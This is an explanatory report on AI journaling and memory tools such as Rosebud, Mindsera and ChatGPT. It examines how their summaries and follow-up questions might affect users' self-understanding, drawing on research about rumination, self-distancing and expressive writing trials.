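# Can AI tools that reflect people's self-reports change how they understand themselves?

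## What these tools do with a person's own words

Self-reports are what people write or say about their own feelings, thoughts, symptoms or traits. A reflective assistant is an AI tool that summarises self-reports, labels them, finds patterns in them or asks questions about them. Some are journals built for the purpose, such as Rosebud, Mindsera, Reflection and Day One. Others are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which now carry details about the user from one conversation to the next. Both kinds use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, to write their replies.

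People who keep a diary can reread what they wrote. A reflective assistant also gives them text that software has generated from their entries, such as a weekly summary, a list of recurring moods, or a question about last month. The makers hope this text helps people understand themselves. Some researchers worry that it could give people a distorted or overly fixed account of who they are. The outcome depends partly on how the software produces the text, and the makers' help pages describe much of that process.

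### From the entry to the summary and back

The person starts by writing or dictating an entry, but their words may already be answers to an AI's questions. Reflection advertises a journal that "writes back", in which the user presses Enter and an AI coach replies on the next line of the entry. Day One lets users talk through the day with an AI and then turn the conversation into a journal entry.

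These tools store the user's entry and often a shorter version of it. Rosebud tells subscribers that its memory records "the important stuff you mention" but doesn't say what counts as important. Mindsera keeps a Memory Profile, a set of bullet points about the user that it updates every night and uses in later exchanges. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves separate topics during the conversation and leaves out health, religion, politics and similar matters unless the user opts in. Google's Gemini has a setting, on by default, that keeps key details and preferences from past chats. ChatGPT's system is broader. A background process draws on many conversations at once and writes a running account of the user, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*.

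Users can inspect and correct much of this, within limits. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the summary page is only a high-level view, and that the sources shown under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes a topic come up less often but does not delete the original. OpenAI has also worked on updating stale memories, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Unlike a trip, a struggle with confidence has no set end date, so it is harder to see what would prompt the software to retire a note about it.

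When the person writes again, the tool fetches earlier material that looks relevant. Day One's *Daily Chat* adds its stored notes on routines, relationships and recurring themes to each new conversation. Rosebud warns that its memory handles topics better than dates, and recommends asking about patterns in "my relationship to work" rather than about last Tuesday. An optional experimental setting improves its handling of time. Trouble with dates seems a weakness in a tool for self-understanding, because an entry about dreading work in February can resurface in June when the topic matches, with little to tell the reader that four months have passed.

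*The 6 Best AI Journaling Apps for Mental Wellness (2026)* (Bader, 2026) sorts the features that work across entries into four kinds: answers to the user's questions, unprompted reports, memory that carries over into new conversations, and charts of change over time. Bader is Rosebud's chief executive and ranks Rosebud first, but the categories are useful. Rosebud says its own weekly report covers mood trends, key themes, a "Cast of Characters" of significant people in the entries, and up to five insights. Anyone who writes more than 1,500 words in a week can unlock a longer analysis, so a person who writes more when upset will get the most detailed reports about their worst weeks. General assistants have begun to offer something similar. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes an optional end-of-year feature that picks out themes from a user's conversations in 2025.

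Some tools also label the writer's emotions and personality. Mindsera detects emotions from the words and phrases in an entry, using the psychologist Robert Plutchik's small set of basic emotions. Across the whole journal, it counts how often each emotion appears and analyses the writer's personality using the Big Five, a standard model of five broad traits such as extraversion. The company says its Memory Profile "doesn't infer or assume things". That may be true of the bullet points, but the personality analysis is an inference from diary entries, and the same user sees both.

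The tool then asks questions. One Rosebud mode adds a perspective and a single pointed question, while another asks three questions without commentary, for people who prefer to stay with their own thoughts. In a separate feature, Rosebud suggests questions that users can ask their journal, including "What do I avoid talking about?" This question presupposes that they avoid something, and the software has to answer it from a record of what they did talk about.

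The person reads the tool's output and writes the next entry, which is stored with the earlier ones. Suppose someone writes that they snapped at their partner after a tense phone call with their mother, and that the couple then cooked dinner and had a nice evening. A summary might keep "irritability towards partner" and drop the dinner. A week later, the tool asks what causes the irritability. The person, who had never used that word, writes a paragraph explaining it, and the tool then has a whole paragraph on irritability to use in its next summary.

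Both makers and researchers compare these tools to mirrors. Mindsera sells its personality analysis as a "mirror", the Child Mind Institute has named its journal for teenagers Mirror, and *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, has a category for AI as an "intimate mirror". But these tools select some passages, compress them, label them and bring the result back later, whereas a mirror shows everything in front of it and keeps no record. Much of this is why people use the tools, since few want to reread 1,500 words every Sunday. The Child Mind Institute tells its users that the summary may be wrong and is not meant to tell them what to think.

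### A true summary of the wrong month

A summary can mislead even if the software makes no mistakes, because people do not write on a random sample of days.

Suppose a person has nine bad days and 21 good ones in a 30-day month, and writes on 80% of the bad days and 20% of the good ones. Those rates are assumed, but the pattern is a reasonable one for this kind of product, since Bader advises readers that "The app that helps is the one you'll open on a bad day." On average, the journal would then have 7.2 entries from bad days (9 × 0.8) and 4.2 from good days (21 × 0.2), for a total of 11.4. Bad days would account for 63% of the entries even though they made up only 30% of the month.

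An assistant could read all those entries, label every mood correctly and accurately report that most entries came from bad days. But a person who took the report as a description of their month would think it had about 19 bad days, when it had nine.

In a given month, the share of journal entries that come from bad days depends on how much more likely the person is to write on a bad day than on a good one. Someone who writes on 80% of bad days and 20% of good ones is four times as likely to write on a bad day, so in a month with 9 bad days and 21 good ones, 63% of the entries would come from bad days. If they were only twice as likely, the share would be 46%. If they were equally likely to write on either kind of day, the journal would match the month on average, however seldom they wrote. Someone who writes on 80% of good days and 20% of bad ones would have a journal in which fewer than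 10% of entries came from bad days, and could come away with too rosy a picture. The length of entries also affects the balance. If bad-day entries in the first example were twice as long as good-day entries, bad days would account for 77% of the words.

A paper diary has the same gaps, but its reader sees the blank dates and has to draw their own conclusion about the month. A generated summary supplies the conclusion, and the makers' wording does not always distinguish the journal from the user's life. Mindsera promises that its mobile app will show the emotions "present in your journal", which is all the software has access to. For the web version, the same page promises "an overview of your emotional states". Rosebud invites users to ask "Have I been feeling more confident lately?", but the app can answer only from the days on which they wrote. A summary could avoid most of the problem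 by including the number of entries and the number of days without one, for example "Seven of your eleven entries describe a bad day, and you wrote nothing on nineteen days."

The error could also grow from one round to the next. Suppose the report leads the person to treat the journal as a place for bad days, and the next month they write on 90% of bad days and 10% of good ones. If they have nine bad days again, the share of entries from bad days rises to 79%, even though their life has not got worse. Whether people actually respond like this is an empirical question.

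### What might change in the person

Self-concept is the set of traits and qualities a person believes they have, such as being shy, reliable or bad with money. Narrative identity is the story they tell about how they became who they are and where they are going. A healthy narrative is open to revision, while a fixed narrative no longer changes when new experience contradicts it. Fixed narratives are one of three outcomes that people worry about with reflective assistants. This could happen if an assistant stored a label from March and kept repeating it until it felt like a plain fact about the person.

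The other two worries, rumination and symptom focus, concern attention. Rumination is repeated, passive thinking about one's distress, its causes and its consequences. A tool might prompt this repetition by following an unhappy entry with three more questions about it. Symptom focus is sustained attention to possible signs of illness or distress, which can lead a person to notice and report more of them. A daily anxiety chart, for example, gives someone a reason to keep checking for anxiety.

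None of this strictly requires AI. Measuring or recording a thought, feeling or behaviour can change it, even with a pencil and a mood chart. This effect is called reactivity. So if a study finds that people changed after a month with an AI journal, it needs to compare them with people who kept an ordinary journal to show that the AI caused the change.

Despite these worries, the tools might also offer insight. Reflection's *AI Journaling Apps* gives the example of a user who asks for every entry in which they felt overwhelmed and discovers that most of them follow conversations with one person. That would be worth knowing and hard to spot from memory. But the same feature also produces the false patterns. If the user writes mainly after seeing that person, the link may have more to do with when they write than with what upsets them, and a false pattern would feel the same to them as a real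 one.

A change in self-understanding is a change in what people believe or say about themselves: the traits they ascribe to themselves, the story they tell about their past, or their estimate of how they usually feel. The change should still be there some time after the session. It is easy to confuse with a change in mood. Someone who writes about a divorce may feel low for an evening without changing what they believe about themselves. Someone else may feel relieved and also conclude, for the first time, that they drive others away. The second person's self-understanding has changed, but a mood questionnaire would record an improvement.

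The new belief may not be true. In the example of the 30-day month, a researcher could check by asking the person how many bad days they had, before and after they read the summary, and comparing their answers with the correct number. A change from 15 to nine would be insight, while a change from nine to 19 would make their self-understanding less accurate. The researcher couldn't distinguish these changes by asking people whether they feel they know themselves better. *AI-Mediated Self* describes a similar danger in a neighbouring field. In a study by Kollerup and colleagues, chatbots that encouraged people through a health self-examination raised their belief in their own abilities, but also left them overestimating how well they could diagnose themselves.

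### What researchers have looked at so far

Two reviews from October 2026 cover the academic research. In *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) screened 1,907 papers and kept 45 that tested LLM tools for tracking, reflecting on or regulating one's own emotions. Of those 45, 38 appeared in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Thirteen of the tools support some form of journaling, and others are chatbots, smart mirrors, robots and virtual-reality rooms.

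Most of the 45 studies are small. Twenty-seven had 25 participants or fewer, and only four had more than 100. In 35, researchers compared participants with themselves, either before and after using the tool or with and without it. Only seven studies compared separate groups, a design better suited to effects that might build up over weeks and persist after a person switches to a plain diary. In one of the seven, which ran for 24 days, Nguyen and colleagues compared standard self-monitoring with a chatbot that helped people name their feelings precisely. This is close to the comparison needed to test for reactivity, although the outcome measured was skill at regulating emotion. Twenty-eight studies lasted a week or longer, but a week is a short time in which to look for a change in someone's life story.

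The participants were mostly young and at universities. One study involved adolescents under 18, and one involved two older adults. Thirty-two of the 45 studies recruited from the general population without selecting for distress, so this literature may include very few people who already ruminate a lot, who are presumably at greatest risk.

Liu and colleagues recorded how researchers built and tested the tools, and did not tally benefits or harms. The weaknesses they stress are the conversion of sensor data into text before the model processes it, the effort the tools require from tired users, and the campus samples. The first matters for labelling because, they point out, software that misreads a person's state at the start can conduct the whole supportive conversation on a false premise. Their search covered only peer-reviewed papers in English, which excludes most of the commercial apps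 people pay for. The industry is fairly candid about this gap in the evidence. Bader calls research on journaling with AI early-stage and tells readers to distrust any app, including Rosebud, that implies it has been proven to work.

*AI-Mediated Self*, the other review, focuses more on the self than on the tools. It covers 102 papers that appeared by July 2025 in 15 conferences and journals on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. In 54 of them, the AI acts as an "intimate mirror", becoming part of a person's inner dialogue. The review distinguishes six ways of treating the self. The rarest, found in 30 papers, treats it as an evolving life story, and changes to that story would take the longest to observe. By comparison, 59 papers treat the self as a matter of psychological needs and abilities such as confidence.

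The review assigns 48 papers to a group of risks that includes distorted confidence, regret, and reflection that turns into rumination. That count reflects how widely researchers share the concern more than how often the harm occurs. In one of the studies behind the point about rumination, Huang and colleagues asked people to complete stories about imaginary AI copies of themselves that had lived other lives. Some participants said they feared they would regret more and blame themselves more, but they were predicting the effects of something they had not used. The evidence on life stories written with AI is a little firmer. Fitzsimons and colleagues found that American teenagers who used LLMs for college application essays produced accounts that were less personally meaningful than those they wrote alone, yet saw the AI versions as better. This finding may not apply to journal entries, which,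 unlike application essays, are not usually written to impress a stranger.

*AI-Mediated Self* acknowledges this mixture of findings, design experiments and anticipated problems, and leaves causal claims to the individual studies. It calls for research that follows the same people over time, because a tool's effects in the first weeks may differ from its effects once people use it habitually.

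## When thinking about oneself turns into rumination

Reflective assistants ask people to think about themselves, often when they feel bad. Psychologists have studied the effects of such thinking for more than thirty years, mostly with questionnaires and short laboratory tasks. The effects depend a good deal on the person and on how they think about themselves.

Most of this research builds on response styles theory, which the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema set out in *Responses to depression and their effects on the duration of depressive episodes* (1991). She proposed that the length of a depression depends partly on how the person responds to it. She predicted that people who dwell on their symptoms, and on the possible causes and consequences, would stay depressed longer than people who distract themselves. Low mood makes thinking more negative, so the longer someone dwells on their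 problems in that state, the more bad memories they recall and the more gloomy predictions they make. Meanwhile, they put off doing anything about the problems.

Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema (1998) give examples of typical ruminative thoughts, such as "What's wrong with me that I feel this way?" As an alternative, they recommend lifting the mood first with something pleasant or neutral, and then working on the problem. An AI journal that responds to an unhappy entry by asking about the unhappiness reverses that order.

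In an early diary study (1993), Nolen-Hoeksema, Morrow and Fredrickson had 79 people record their moods and their responses to them for 30 days. The more people ruminated, the longer their low moods lasted, even after accounting for how bad the mood was to begin with. *Rethinking Rumination* (2008), a later review by Nolen-Hoeksema, Wisco and Lyubomirsky, however, found that rumination predicted who would become depressed more consistently than how long they would stay depressed.

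### The eight-minute experiment

Nolen-Hoeksema and Morrow developed a rumination induction, a procedure that gets people to ruminate on request, to test whether rumination causes low mood. Diaries cannot show this, because people who feel worse also have more to ruminate about. *The Potential of Wearable Sensors for Detecting Cognitive Rumination*, a review of ways to measure rumination, describes the original version, in which people receive 45 prompts over eight minutes, including "think about what your feelings might mean". A comparison group spends the eight minutes picturing scenes unrelated to themselves, such as a fire darting round a log. The researchers then compare the two groups' moods.

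None of the prompts mentions anything bad. Nolen-Hoeksema expected people in a low mood to supply the negative content themselves, and they did. Watkins (2008) reviewed the experiments that followed in *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought*. Among people who already felt low, rumination left mood worse than distraction did. It also brought back more negative memories, made the future look bleaker, and impaired concentration and social problem-solving. Depressed patients showed the same pattern as students with low mood. The same prompts did not harm people in an ordinary mood. In one experiment by Joormann and Siemer, people without depressive symptoms who ruminated after being put in a sad mood recalled more positive memories. A user's starting mood therefore matters a lot for a product whose makers recommend it for bad days.

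*Reflecting on rumination* (Watkins and Roberts, 2020) also reports that rumination makes people worse at solving their problems, even though ruminators say it gives them more insight into those problems. A user who praises an AI journal for its insights could be describing the feeling of insight that comes with rumination.

One weakness of the induction is its comparison group. Distraction lifts mood, so a gap between the groups could mean that rumination did harm, that distraction did good, or both. Watkins points out that giving the comparison group nothing to do would not settle the matter, because people in a low mood may well ruminate anyway. Some experiments on worry, which is closely related to rumination, did include a group with no instructions, and the worriers still ended up in a lower mood. Some of the harm is therefore probably real. But a reflective assistant should also be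 compared with what the person would otherwise have been doing, since someone already lying awake going over an argument may lose nothing by typing it out.

### Brooding and reflection

Many people think about themselves a lot without becoming miserable. In 1999 Trapnell and Campbell tried to explain why people who habitually attend to their inner lives tend to have both more self-knowledge and more distress, which they called the self-absorption paradox. They noticed that this habit was associated with two different personality traits, neuroticism and openness to experience, and suggested that questionnaires had been combining two separate habits. They called these rumination, which is a response to threats, losses and injustices, and reflection, which is motivated by curiosity. One of their questionnaire items for reflection is "I love analyzing why I do things".

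Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema (2003), in *Rumination Reconsidered*, found a similar split within Nolen-Hoeksema's own questionnaire, which asks people what they do when they feel sad. They dropped 12 of its 22 items because these overlapped with symptoms of depression ("Think about how sad you feel"), and that overlap alone could have produced a link between rumination scores and depression. The other ten items fell into two sets of five. One set, brooding, includes "Why can't I handle things better?" and "Why do I have problems other people don't have?" The other, reflection, includes "Write down what you are thinking and analyze it", which nearly describes keeping an AI journal. It also includes analysing one's personality to understand why one is depressed, which Mindsera's personality feature could partly do for the user.

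The analysis covered 1,130 Californian adults interviewed twice, a year apart. Brooding at the first interview had a correlation of 0.44 with depression at the time and 0.37 with depression a year later, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. For reflection, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.08. When the researchers controlled for earlier depression and for the other style of thinking, brooding predicted more depression a year later (a standardised coefficient of 0.16) and reflection predicted slightly less (−0.06). People who brooded also tended to feel they had little control over their lives, while people who reflected did not.

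Reflection's protective effect is tiny and appears only after statistical adjustment. Reflection and brooding are also somewhat correlated (0.37), so a person who reflects when sad is more likely than average to brood too.

Later research has supported the case against brooding better than the case for reflection. *Attentional Disengagement Deficits Predict Brooding, but Not Reflection, Over a One-Year Period* cites many studies that link brooding to current and worsening depression. *Memory Specificity and Mindfulness Jointly Moderate the Effect of Reflective Pondering* cites studies that link reflection to worse outcomes too. Marroquin and colleagues found that reflection was associated with more depression among people who cope less actively. In another study, it predicted suicidal thoughts among people who had previously attempted suicide, and in a large community sample it predicted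 suicidal thoughts a year later. These are correlations, and they may arise because people in serious trouble have more to reflect on. Still, they make it hard to argue that an assistant is safe as long as it encourages reflection and avoids brooding.

### Why-questions and how-questions

Watkins looked for the difference in the style of thinking. Abstract thinking focuses on causes, meanings and implications, while concrete thinking focuses on what happened, in what order, and what to do next. *Development and validation of a measure of concrete and abstract thinking* gives "why is this always happening to me?" as an example of an abstract thought and "what can I do next?" as an example of a concrete one.

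The distinction also applies to the words people use for themselves. Someone who spends an afternoon on the sofa can describe themselves abstractly, as lazy, or concretely, as tired. Unlike tiredness, laziness seems to explain more than that afternoon, such as an unfinished job application. Generalising like this can help people after a success. After a failure, it can make one bad event seem like proof of general inadequacy, and it leaves the person with no specific idea of what to change.

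Watkins and his colleagues tested this by changing the induction. They asked depressed patients to dwell on their feelings and symptoms as before, but told some to focus on the experience of those feelings and others to think about their causes, meanings and consequences. Patients who focused on the experience made fewer sweeping judgments such as "I am worthless", solved social problems better and recalled their past in more specific detail. This is hard to reconcile with response styles theory, in which dwelling itself causes the harm, because both groups dwelt on the same unhappy material.

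In a 2004 experiment that comes close to journalling, the wording of a writing prompt affected some people's mood into the next day. Watkins had participants fail at something and then write about it, randomly assigning them prompts like "Why did you feel this way?" or "How did you feel moment-by-moment?" Among those who answered the why-prompts, people who tend to stay preoccupied with failures were in a worse mood twelve hours later. That tendency made no such difference among those who answered the how-prompts.

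Much of this evidence comes from Watkins's group, and he receives royalties from a manual for a therapy that targets rumination. But Watkins and Roberts also list results from independent teams. In those studies, abstract thinking increased regret after people wrote about a past decision, slowed decision-making in people with low mood, and led students with low mood to generalise more from negative material.

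A harder test is whether practice in concrete thinking can treat depression. *Concreteness training reduces dysphoria* (Watkins and Moberly, 2009), a pilot study, found that a week of concreteness exercises plus relaxation reduced depressive symptoms more than relaxation alone. *Guided self-help concreteness training as an intervention for major depression* (Watkins, Taylor and colleagues, 2011) then reported a trial with 121 depressed patients from 15 general practices in Devon, England. The trial randomly assigned 42 to usual care, 40 to usual care plus concreteness training and 39 to usual care plus relaxation training. Both kinds of training began with a 90-minute session, followed by up to three phone calls and a recorded exercise of 15 to 30 minutes a day for at least six weeks. In the concreteness exercise, patients pictured the sensory details of a recent upsetting event, traced how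 it had unfolded, including any warning signs, and chose specific next steps.

After eight weeks, the concreteness group scored 4.28 points lower than the usual-care group on a 52-point interview scale of depression (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 7.26). The effect size (d) was 0.76, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. The advantage over relaxation was only 1.98 points (interval −1.14 to 5.11), and the trial was too small to show whether concrete thinking relieves depression better than learning to relax one's muscles. But concreteness training reduced rumination and overgeneralisation more than relaxation did, and raters who did not know which group a patient was in judged the concreteness group's explanations of bad events to be more specific.

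The training changed how patients thought, but the trial detected no extra relief. Three months after treatment, the training's advantage over usual care had disappeared on the interview scale, although patients who received it still did better on two self-report questionnaires.

The same exercises could run on a phone. *Does an app designed to reduce repetitive negative thinking decrease depression* is the protocol for RETHINK, a trial comparing concreteness training with a fuller programme for young people. When the protocol was written, nobody had tested concreteness training by itself as a way of preventing mental health problems in people at risk.

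### Asking why from a distance

Kross, Ayduk and Mischel agreed that analysing one's feelings often backfires, but they attributed this to the viewpoint people take. In *When asking "why" does not hurt* (2005), they had people recall a time when someone made them very angry. Some relived it through their own eyes (self-immersion), and others watched it as an observer would (self-distancing). Within each group, the researchers asked some people to focus on what they had felt and others on why. Participants who asked why from a distance felt less anger as they thought about the event. A second experiment replicated this result, whether or not the quarrel had since been resolved.

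Kross (2009), in *When the Self Becomes Other*, explains the effect by what people think about. People who revisit a scene from inside it recount who said what and how it felt, while those who view it from outside are more likely to reinterpret it, with thoughts like "I understand why the fight happened". Kross also describes a comparison between distancing and distraction, the remedy that response styles theory recommends. The two worked equally well at first. When participants thought about the same depressing memory again a day later, or a week later in a second study, those who had distanced themselves were the least upset and reported the fewest recurring thoughts about it in the meantime.

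People can get this distance by picturing themselves from outside, referring to themselves in the third person or looking back from an imagined future, according to *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences*. In the three studies behind *Negative Emotional Events that People Ruminate about Feel Closer in Time*, the more people ruminated about an upsetting event, the more recent it felt (a pooled correlation of −0.39 between rumination and distance in time). An assistant that shows someone an old entry without its date removes one easy source of distance.

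The evidence on distancing since 2005 is mostly favourable but uneven. A meta-analysis in *Unpacking reappraisal* found that distancing reduced negative feelings compared with making no attempt to regulate them, but the effect size varied across studies, perhaps because researchers implemented distancing differently.

It is also unclear how far the findings extend to people who are ill. Kross wrote in 2009 that nobody yet knew whether the technique worked in clinical depression or anxiety. In *"Asking Why" From a Distance*, Kross, Deldin and colleagues (2012) studied depression because, they note, healthy people tend to benefit from analysing bad experiences, whereas depressed people who try it on their own often ruminate and feel worse.

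### One entry, three questions

In the diary entry from earlier, a person snapped at their partner after a tense phone call with their mother, then had a nice evening cooking dinner. An assistant could follow up on this entry in at least three ways. The predictions below extend each theory to a case its authors did not test.

| Follow-up question | Response styles theory | Watkins's account | Kross's account |
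|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstract:** "Why do you get so irritable with people you love?" | Prolongs a low mood; harmless in a good one | Harmful when mood is low; invites a verdict on the whole person | Harmful if the writer relives the scene while answering |
| **Concrete:** "What happened between hanging up and snapping, and what could you do after the next call?" | Prolongs a low mood until the writer turns to the next call | Helpful | Risky, because it has the writer replay the scene from inside |
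| **Distanced:** "Picture the evening as if you were watching from the doorway. Why did that person snap?" | Prolongs a low mood | Uncertain: it asks for a cause, but of one particular evening | Helpful |

All three accounts predict that the abstract question will cause trouble when the writer feels low. Software could easily end up asking it, because a label like "irritability towards partner" already presents one evening's irritability as a trait. On Nolen-Hoeksema's view, the best reply to someone in a low mood might be to ask about the dinner.

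Watkins and Kross disagree about specific detail, which Watkins treats as the cure for rumination and Kross thinks feeds it. Part of the conflict may come from the word "abstract". The ruminator's "why" tends to have no obvious answer, whereas the reconstrual Kross has in mind is a conclusion that lets the person stop. The exercises also differed. The Devon patients practised on mildly to moderately upsetting events and finished by choosing a next step, while participants in the 2005 experiments recalled overwhelming anger. *The Wise Mind Balances the Abstract and the Concrete* suggests more broadly that good judgment draws on both kinds of thought. If so, an assistant should probably start with what happened and leave the larger meaning until the writer has some distance from it. That sequence seems reasonable, but none of these experiments tested it.

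### From eight minutes to several months

Because researchers assign the prompts at random, induction studies can show that a few minutes of neutral questions about feelings leave a person with low mood feeling worse than distraction would. They provide much less evidence about the following week. Participants answer once, when an experimenter asks them to, whereas someone with an AI journal chooses when to use it, can close the app, and may return repeatedly. Repetition might deepen the effect, or the user might get bored and skip the questions. The studies also measure mood, memory and problem solving far more often than beliefs about the self. The "I am worthless" judgments are the closest measure of those beliefs, but they may not last beyond the laboratory exercise.

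Studies of daily life fill some of the gap. Moberly and Watkins signalled people at random times on an electronic watch and found that dwelling on oneself at one signal predicted a worse mood at the next, about an hour and a half later on average. This held after they accounted for the earlier mood. Watkins and Roberts report that a tendency to ruminate also predicts depression six weeks to five years later. But these studies follow people who ruminate of their own accord, and many of the studies did not account for earlier episodes of depression, which could have caused both the rumination and the relapse.

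Watkins and Roberts offer an explanation of how brief effects could become lasting ones. They argue that rumination becomes a habit when a person repeatedly responds to low mood with the same abstract analysis, until the mood alone triggers it. On this view, an assistant that asked "why" on every bad evening would be giving its user practice at ruminating. Thinking styles do change with practice: the Devon patients' rumination fell over eight weeks, and in a laboratory study, people trained to think concretely reacted less strongly to a later upset than people trained to think abstractly.

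There is less evidence that prompting from other people can build the habit of ruminating. In one study that followed schoolchildren for several years, mothers' encouragement to focus on feelings during a hard maths task helped explain why girls' rumination later increased more than boys'. In an experiment by McGuirk and colleagues, people failed at an impossible anagram task. Some did the task in a room with motivational posters and well-being books, where the experimenter stressed staying positive, and they ruminated more about the failure than people in a plain room. An app that promises to make its users happier might have a similar effect.

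A direct test would reverse the Devon trial by assigning people to answer abstract questions about their low moods every day for weeks. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve that for depressed patients.

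## Trials of expressive writing

In trials of expressive writing, people write privately about their deepest thoughts and feelings on a stressful event, usually in a few short sessions. Researchers have run these trials with thousands of people and checked on them weeks or months later. Because the trials use random assignment, real events and long follow-ups, they are better evidence of lasting effects than eight-minute rumination tasks.

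### Twenty minutes on three days

The psychologists James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall ran the first experiment in 1986. They had college students write about a trauma of their own or a neutral topic, such as the room they were sitting in. Those who wrote about a trauma later reported fewer doctor visits and fewer physical complaints.

Most later trials copied this design. Participants typically write for 20 minutes on three consecutive days (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018, *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms*). They ignore spelling and grammar and keep writing until the time is up. The standard instructions suggest linking the topic to relationships, to the past or future, or to "who you would like to be or who you are now". So participants write about themselves as well as the event, but researchers have mostly measured their health and mood afterwards rather than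 their beliefs about themselves.

There are three main explanations of why expressive writing might help. Pennebaker first proposed that holding back thoughts and feelings takes effort and keeps the body aroused, so disclosing them on paper should bring relief. The second is habituation: people who confront a painful memory several times without bad consequences react to it less and less. Exposure therapy for trauma relies on the same process. The third is that writing turns scattered memories into a coherent story, which the person can then understand and put aside. Pennebaker came to this view after word counts of participants' essays showed that people who used more causal words, such as "because", and more insight words, such as "realize", benefited more.

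Some evidence counts against each explanation. Smyth (1998) points out in *Written Emotional Expression*, an early meta-analysis, that if disclosure works by releasing what people have held back, writing about old traumas should help most. But people who could write about past or current traumas improved more on bodily measures than people restricted to past ones. If writing works through habituation, distress should rise at first, and it did rise in the short term, with a large effect (d = 0.84). But the studies with larger rises in distress did not report larger benefits.

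The evidence for story-building was mostly correlational. People whose essays became more coherent from one session to the next tended to improve more, but people who are already recovering may find it easier to write a coherent essay. Smyth adds that reaction-time tests had shown no sign of the change in thinking that the theory predicts.

Which explanation is right matters a lot for a reflective assistant. If writing helps through disclosure or habituation, people need only a blank page. If it helps by producing a coherent story, the software could draft one for them. But if the benefit comes from organising the story themselves, an automatic summary might replace the part of the exercise that helps.

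### Why the average effect shrank

Smyth pooled 13 randomised experiments with 806 healthy participants and found an average effect size of 0.47, which is close to medium and similar to that of other psychological treatments. The measures ranged from mood and doctor visits to immune cells and college grades, all taken at least a month after the writing. Pennebaker was an author of eight of the 13 studies. The other five had a slightly larger average effect, so the result did not depend on his laboratory.

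Later meta-analyses found much smaller benefits. Frisina and colleagues (2004) looked at people with physical or mental health problems and found a small benefit for physical health and no reliable benefit for psychological health. Frattaroli (2006) pooled 146 studies, including many dissertations, and found a small overall effect. Reinhold and colleagues then looked only at depressive symptoms in physically healthy adults without post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Across 39 trials with 4,009 participants, they found a very small benefit immediately after the writing, but it was gone by the first follow-up, on average six months later. Guo (2023), summarised in Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*, found slightly more favourable results for depression, anxiety and stress.

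| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Average effect (positive = writing helped) |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth (1998) | Health, mood and functioning | 0.47 |
| Frisina and colleagues (2004) | Physical health | 0.21 |
| Frattaroli (2006) | Health, mood and functioning | 0.15 |
| Reinhold and colleagues (2018) | Depressive symptoms | 0.09 right after writing; 0.03 at follow-up, not distinguishable from zero |
| Guo (2023) | Depression, anxiety and stress | 0.12 |

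If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means that a randomly chosen writer has a 63% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen member of the control group. With an effect of 0.15 the chance is 54%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

Part of the decline comes from differences in what was averaged. Reinhold and colleagues counted only depressive symptoms and left out people selected for physical illness or trauma. Earlier meta-analyses had suggested that physically ill people gain more from writing than people under psychological stress. These differences cannot explain the whole decline, because Smyth's effect on psychological well-being alone was 0.66. That figure came from only nine studies, and their results varied widely. Averages from a few small studies often fall as more trials are added, which seems the most likely explanation here.

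Two other possible explanations look less convincing. One is publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, which can inflate an average. But in Smyth's sample the unpublished studies reported larger gains in well-being than the published ones (1.04 against 0.25), and Reinhold and colleagues found no sign of publication bias. The other is that participants were too well to improve. Reinhold and colleagues found that in about 40% of the comparisons with usable data, the writers' average score started above the cut-off for mild depression, and the more depressed samples gained no more than the others.

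They concluded that brief, unguided writing should not count as a treatment for depressive symptoms, and suggested using it as the control condition in trials of other treatments. Guo's results differ from theirs in both size and timing, since Guo found that the benefit emerges only after a delay. A few trials can easily change the pattern of results when effects are this close to zero.

In more recent reviews, the benefits vary by outcome. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals* (2026) reports the most consistent gains for depressive and post-traumatic symptoms, while anxiety responded less. In one of the reviewed trials, by Holliday and colleagues, average depression scores fell from 3.93 to 3.03 (d = 0.29), but anxiety scores barely changed. *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations* (2025) covers writing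 on positive topics, such as one's best possible self or a letter of gratitude. The Jerusalem Post's *Positive expressive writing techniques boost wellbeing, systematic review shows* reports that, across the review's 51 articles, happiness and life satisfaction improved most consistently, and the effects on anxiety and depression varied.

An average near zero could mean that writing does nothing for anyone, or that it helps some people and harms others. Reinhold and colleagues lean towards the view that some participants benefit and many do not, because scores within the trials were so spread out. In *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why results were so hard to replicate. They found better outcomes when the instructions encouraged people to accept their emotions and when writers were more engaged.

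### People already searching for meaning

The clearest case of harm comes from a trial by Sbarra and colleagues (2013), who recruited adults who had separated from a spouse about three months earlier. Ninety of them (32 men) completed the writing. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three tasks, all lasting 20 minutes a day for three days. One group did standard expressive writing about the relationship. Another wrote about their feelings as a story with a beginning, a middle and an end. The control group recorded their daily activities without emotions or opinions.

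Both kinds of expressive writing left some participants worse off, although the team had expected to learn which kind worked better. Up to nine months later, participants the researchers had judged to be actively searching for meaning in the separation reported more distress if they had done either kind than if they had recorded their activities. Among the control writers, the people searching for meaning were the least distressed of all. Blue (2012), in *Post-Divorce Journaling May Hinder Healing for Some, UA Study Finds*, calls these people "high ruminators" and reports that the task made little difference to everyone else.

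Sbarra's explanation is that people who already dwell on a loss get worse when told to write about it. Recording errands and appointments may instead have turned their attention to reorganising their lives. This fits the response styles theory of the early rumination researchers, who also recommended turning to something else first.

This result warrants caution because the team had not predicted it and, with about 30 people per task, the number searching for meaning in each group must have been small. The trial also had no group that wrote nothing, so the activity log may itself have helped people, as distraction may have in the rumination experiments.

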